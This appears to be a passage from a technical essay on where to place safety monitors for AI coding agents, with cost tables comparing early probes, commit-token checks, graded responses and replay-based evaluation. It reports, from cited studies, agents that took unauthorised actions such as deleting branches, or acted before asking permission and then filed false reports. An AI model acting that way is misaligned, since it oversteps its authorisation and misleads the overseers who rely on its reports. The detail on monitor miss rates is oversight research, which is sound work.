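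Suppose 1,000 users each make a vague request like "clean up old branches", and 50 of these requests would end in a harmful deletion. The table uses illustrative inputs to compare a monitor at each checkpoint. The figures for plan formation are close to those of Sinha's logistic probe, which forecast a different kind of unsafe call. Nobody has published comparable figures for argument generation.

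| Checkpoint | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Chance that a stop works | Deletions prevented | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan formation | 90% | 34% | 100% | 45 | 323 |
| Argument generation | 90% | 15% | 95% | 43 | 143 |
| Commit token, with the call held | 80% | 5% | 100% | 40 | 48 |

The net saving is the number of deletions prevented times *H*, minus the number of false stops times *C*. The next table uses unrounded counts.

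| *H* | *C* | Plan formation | Argument generation | Commit token | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $20 | $16,040 | $18,525 | $19,050 | Commit token |
| $1,000 | $20 | $38,540 | $39,900 | $39,050 | Argument generation |
| $5,000 | $20 | $218,540 | $210,900 | $199,050 | Plan formation |
| $5,000 | $200 | $160,400 | $185,250 | $190,500 | Commit token |

Only the ratio of *H* to *C* affects the ranking. The commit token is the best checkpoint until the harm is about 35 times as bad as a false stop. Argument generation is best from there to about 80 times, and plan formation is best above that.

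This result, which seems to favor early alarms for very harmful actions, depends on keeping the commit-token monitor's threshold fixed. When *H* is large, the developer can lower that threshold instead of moving the alarm earlier. If the monitor then flagged 90% of harmful runs and 15% of harmless ones, it would prevent 45 deletions, as many as the plan monitor, and its 143 false stops would be fewer than half the plan monitor's. It would also beat both earlier checkpoints in every row. These rates seem realistic for ordinary work, where the fast first stage of Claude Code's classifier does better on both. At the error rates Ji and colleagues measured on their vague requests, however, the commit-token monitor would prevent only 15 deletions and make 303 false stops. A plan monitor might do just as badly.

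If the harness can't pause a tool call before it runs, a stop at the commit token almost never arrives in time, which leaves the two earlier checkpoints to choose between.

A late false stop can also cost more than an early one, for example if it leaves a migration half finished. In the table's first row, the commit token is a worse checkpoint than argument generation if a false stop at the commit token costs more than about $31 and an earlier one still costs $20.

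Delay matters when the harness has to check many calls. Suppose a developer whose time costs $90 an hour, or 2.5 cents a second, is waiting for the agent. A four-second check on one call per request adds only $100 over the 1,000 requests. If each request includes 20 shell commands and the harness checks them all, the delay costs $2,000, and argument generation becomes the best choice in the first row. A two-stage check that averages 0.67 seconds per command reduces the cost of delay to $335, and the commit token remains the best choice by a small margin.

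The table gives plan formation an advantage by assuming that an early stop always works. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram found in *The Agent Knew* (2026) that changing a single turn often only postponed an unauthorised action, because the agent's next turn started from a context that still favoured the action. If one early stop in five only postponed the deletion, the plan monitor would prevent 36 deletions, fewer than either later monitor, and still make the most false stops.

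Waiting briefly before raising an early alarm may reduce this problem. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm only if the predicted risk stays high for several events in a row. The rule made no difference in most of their tests, but it sometimes cut costs by 20% or more and almost never increased them. An agent's monitor can wait like this while the next steps are reversible.

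### Matching the response to the evidence

A bank that suspects card fraud can phone the customer or block the card. The call takes more staff time but does less damage if the suspicion is wrong, so Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues suggest calling when fraud is possible and blocking when it is nearly certain. A harness has a similar range of responses. The costs and success rates below are illustrative, with *H* at $500.

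| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Chance that it prevents the harm | Best response when the probability of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a warning to the agent's context | $1 | 40% | 0.5% to 3.8% |
| Ask the user about the action | $5 | 60% | 3.8% to 9.1% |
| Pause the run until somebody investigates | $20 | 90% | 9.1% to 37.5% |
| Block the action and end the task | $50 | 100% | Above 37.5% |

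The boundaries come from comparing neighbouring responses. A pause prevents 30 percentage points more harm than a question, which is worth $150 when harm is certain, but it costs $15 more when the alarm is false. A pause is therefore better when the probability of harm is above 15 / (15 + 150), or 9.1%.

Closer scrutiny is justified at much lower probabilities of harm, because it interrupts the agent only if a better monitor also finds a problem. Suppose a careful review costs 10 cents, catches 83% of harmful calls and wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless ones, at a cost of $20 each. The review pays for itself when the probability of harm is above about 0.04%.

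This is why a weak early signal can justify scrutiny but not a stop. Among the vague clean-up requests, the plan monitor's alarm is right 45 times out of 368 (12%), which is enough to justify a pause. If only one task in 1,000 were harmful, as might be true of ordinary coding work, the same alarm would be right about 0.26% of the time. That is too low to justify even a warning, but it is about six times the level needed for a careful review.

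Several systems grade their responses in this way:

- *CARE* (2026), a checker for shell commands, allows commands that look safe and denies those with strong evidence of danger. It sends only the ambiguous ones to a language model.
- *NEXUS* (2026) uses a risk score for the whole plan when exactly one of its critical rules is broken. The score decides whether to block the action or ask the user. This raised the share of correct responses by 27 percentage points on the developers' synthetic benchmark.
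- Bhadane and colleagues also take reversibility into account. The same doubt might lead their controller to allow a reversible action under observation but send an irreversible one to a reviewer.

Warnings can do much more harm than their $1 cost in the table suggests. In tests by Vasudev and colleagues, MiniMax's success rate on HotPotQA was 64% with no warning, 36.7% with a standard warning and 24.7% with a warning written for the specific situation. Repeated corrections can also do harm, even in AgentTether, which Zhao and colleagues designed to choose the least disruptive response and leave gaps between corrections. Its corrections during the run rescued 13 banking tasks that advice at the start had not, but spoiled three others. The spoiled tasks received about 29 corrections each, compared with 11 for the rescued ones. Repeated corrections around a necessary step seem to have made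 the agent keep replanning instead of taking it.

Questions work only if the person can give a useful answer. Fayyazi and colleagues combined a mild first response with questions. They built pairs of tasks in which a single fact decides whether an action is authorised, and trained a probe on activations from just before the agent writes a call. The training data included authorised versions of the same actions, so detecting a risky type of action wasn't enough. The probe's AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.58 for a forecast made right after the agent read the deciding fact.

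On the first alarm in a run, their system adjusts the model's activations and makes it rewrite the turn. On later alarms, it asks an approver about the specific action before running it. The researchers started their tests at points where the agent had previously been about to break the rules. With Gemma-4, unauthorised actions fell from 70% of runs to 9%, and the agent still completed all its authorised work. But the approver applied each scenario's permission rules, so it was far more reliable than the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts.

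The harness also has to issue the permission request itself, because agents in the same experiments sometimes acted first and then asked for permission as if the action were still pending. When they did, 70% of their final reports were false, compared with 8% after other unauthorised actions.

### An early probe feeding a check at the commit token

Suppose agents carry out 100,000 ordinary tasks, each with one irreversible call, and 100 of those calls are harmful. An early probe flags 90% of the harmful runs and 34% of the harmless ones. At the commit token, a blocking reviewer catches 83% of harmful calls and wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless ones. A stricter setting catches 93.4% of harmful calls but wrongly stops 8.5% of harmless ones. These rates come from Sinha's probe and Anthropic's classifier, but combining them is only illustrative because the two tests covered different dangers. The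 calculations in the table are also based on the assumption that the monitors' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Harmful calls prevented | False stops | Calls held for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent at the early alarm | 90 | 33,966 | 0 |
| Review only the calls that follow an early alarm | 75 | 136 | 34,056 |
| Review every irreversible call | 83 | 400 | 100,000 |
| Review every irreversible call, more strictly after an early alarm | 92 | 3,151 | 100,000 |

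Stopping at the early alarm would interrupt a third of all harmless work. Using the alarm to choose which calls to review avoids this and cuts reviews by about two-thirds, but it lets through eight more harmful calls than reviewing everything. If a false stop costs $20 and a review costs 10 cents, reviewing fewer calls is worthwhile only when each harmful call costs less than about $1,400. When the harm would cost more, the harness should review every irreversible call.

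The early alarm can still make that review stricter. This prevents 92 harmful calls, compared with 93 when the strict setting is used everywhere, and causes 3,151 false stops instead of about 8,500. The extra false stops relative to the ordinary review are worth accepting once a harmful call costs more than about $5,900.

The monitors' mistakes are probably not independent, and the effect depends on how the monitors work together. If the early probe only selects calls for review, calls that both monitors miss do no extra harm, because the reviewer would have missed them anyway. This setup could prevent between 73 and 83 of the 100 harmful calls, reaching 83 if the probe flags every call the reviewer would catch. If either monitor can stop the agent, shared misses matter much more. Independent monitors would together catch 98 of the 100 harmful calls, but if the reviewer caught only calls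 that the probe had flagged, the pair would catch 90, the same as the probe alone.

The two monitors seem likely to make the same mistakes on the branch deletion, because both have to infer what the user meant from the same vague request. A developer therefore has to run both on the same cases and count how many they both get wrong.

### Judging an alarm when the agent never acted

If the harness blocks a finished command, somebody can read it later and decide whether the block was right, but if the harness stops the agent while the plan is forming, there is no command to read. An agent that would have deleted the branches leaves the same record as one that would have asked first, so the developer can't tell from the logs how many early alarms were false. Without that number, the developer can't reliably estimate *q* or correct the threshold.

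One solution is to replay the run without the stop. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the full state of the simulated robot and its control model at regular points, then restored each state many times and compared the outcomes of different responses. They produced 128,340 continuations from 1,562 original runs. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on standard measures of accuracy and timing. None of the 15 cost comparisons showed that acting on the alarms was better than never intervening.

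The replays also showed that an alarm's value depends on which responses are available. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a point from which the robot could probably have succeeded by carrying on. When the robot could also use a scripted recovery move, the number rose to 34, although the same move made success less likely in some other conditions.

For the branch deletion, a developer could restore the conversation, connect the agent to a copy of the server and replay the rest of the run ten times. If the agent deleted the remote branches in three replays, the chance of deletion was very roughly 30%. The copy has to behave like the real server, and someone has to simulate the user's reply if the agent asks a question.

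A harness that holds calls at the commit token can often avoid replays. After an early alarm, it can let the agent continue under closer scrutiny and compare the alarm with the command the agent writes. This tests the early monitor on real work, and the blocking check can still stop the command before it affects the branches.
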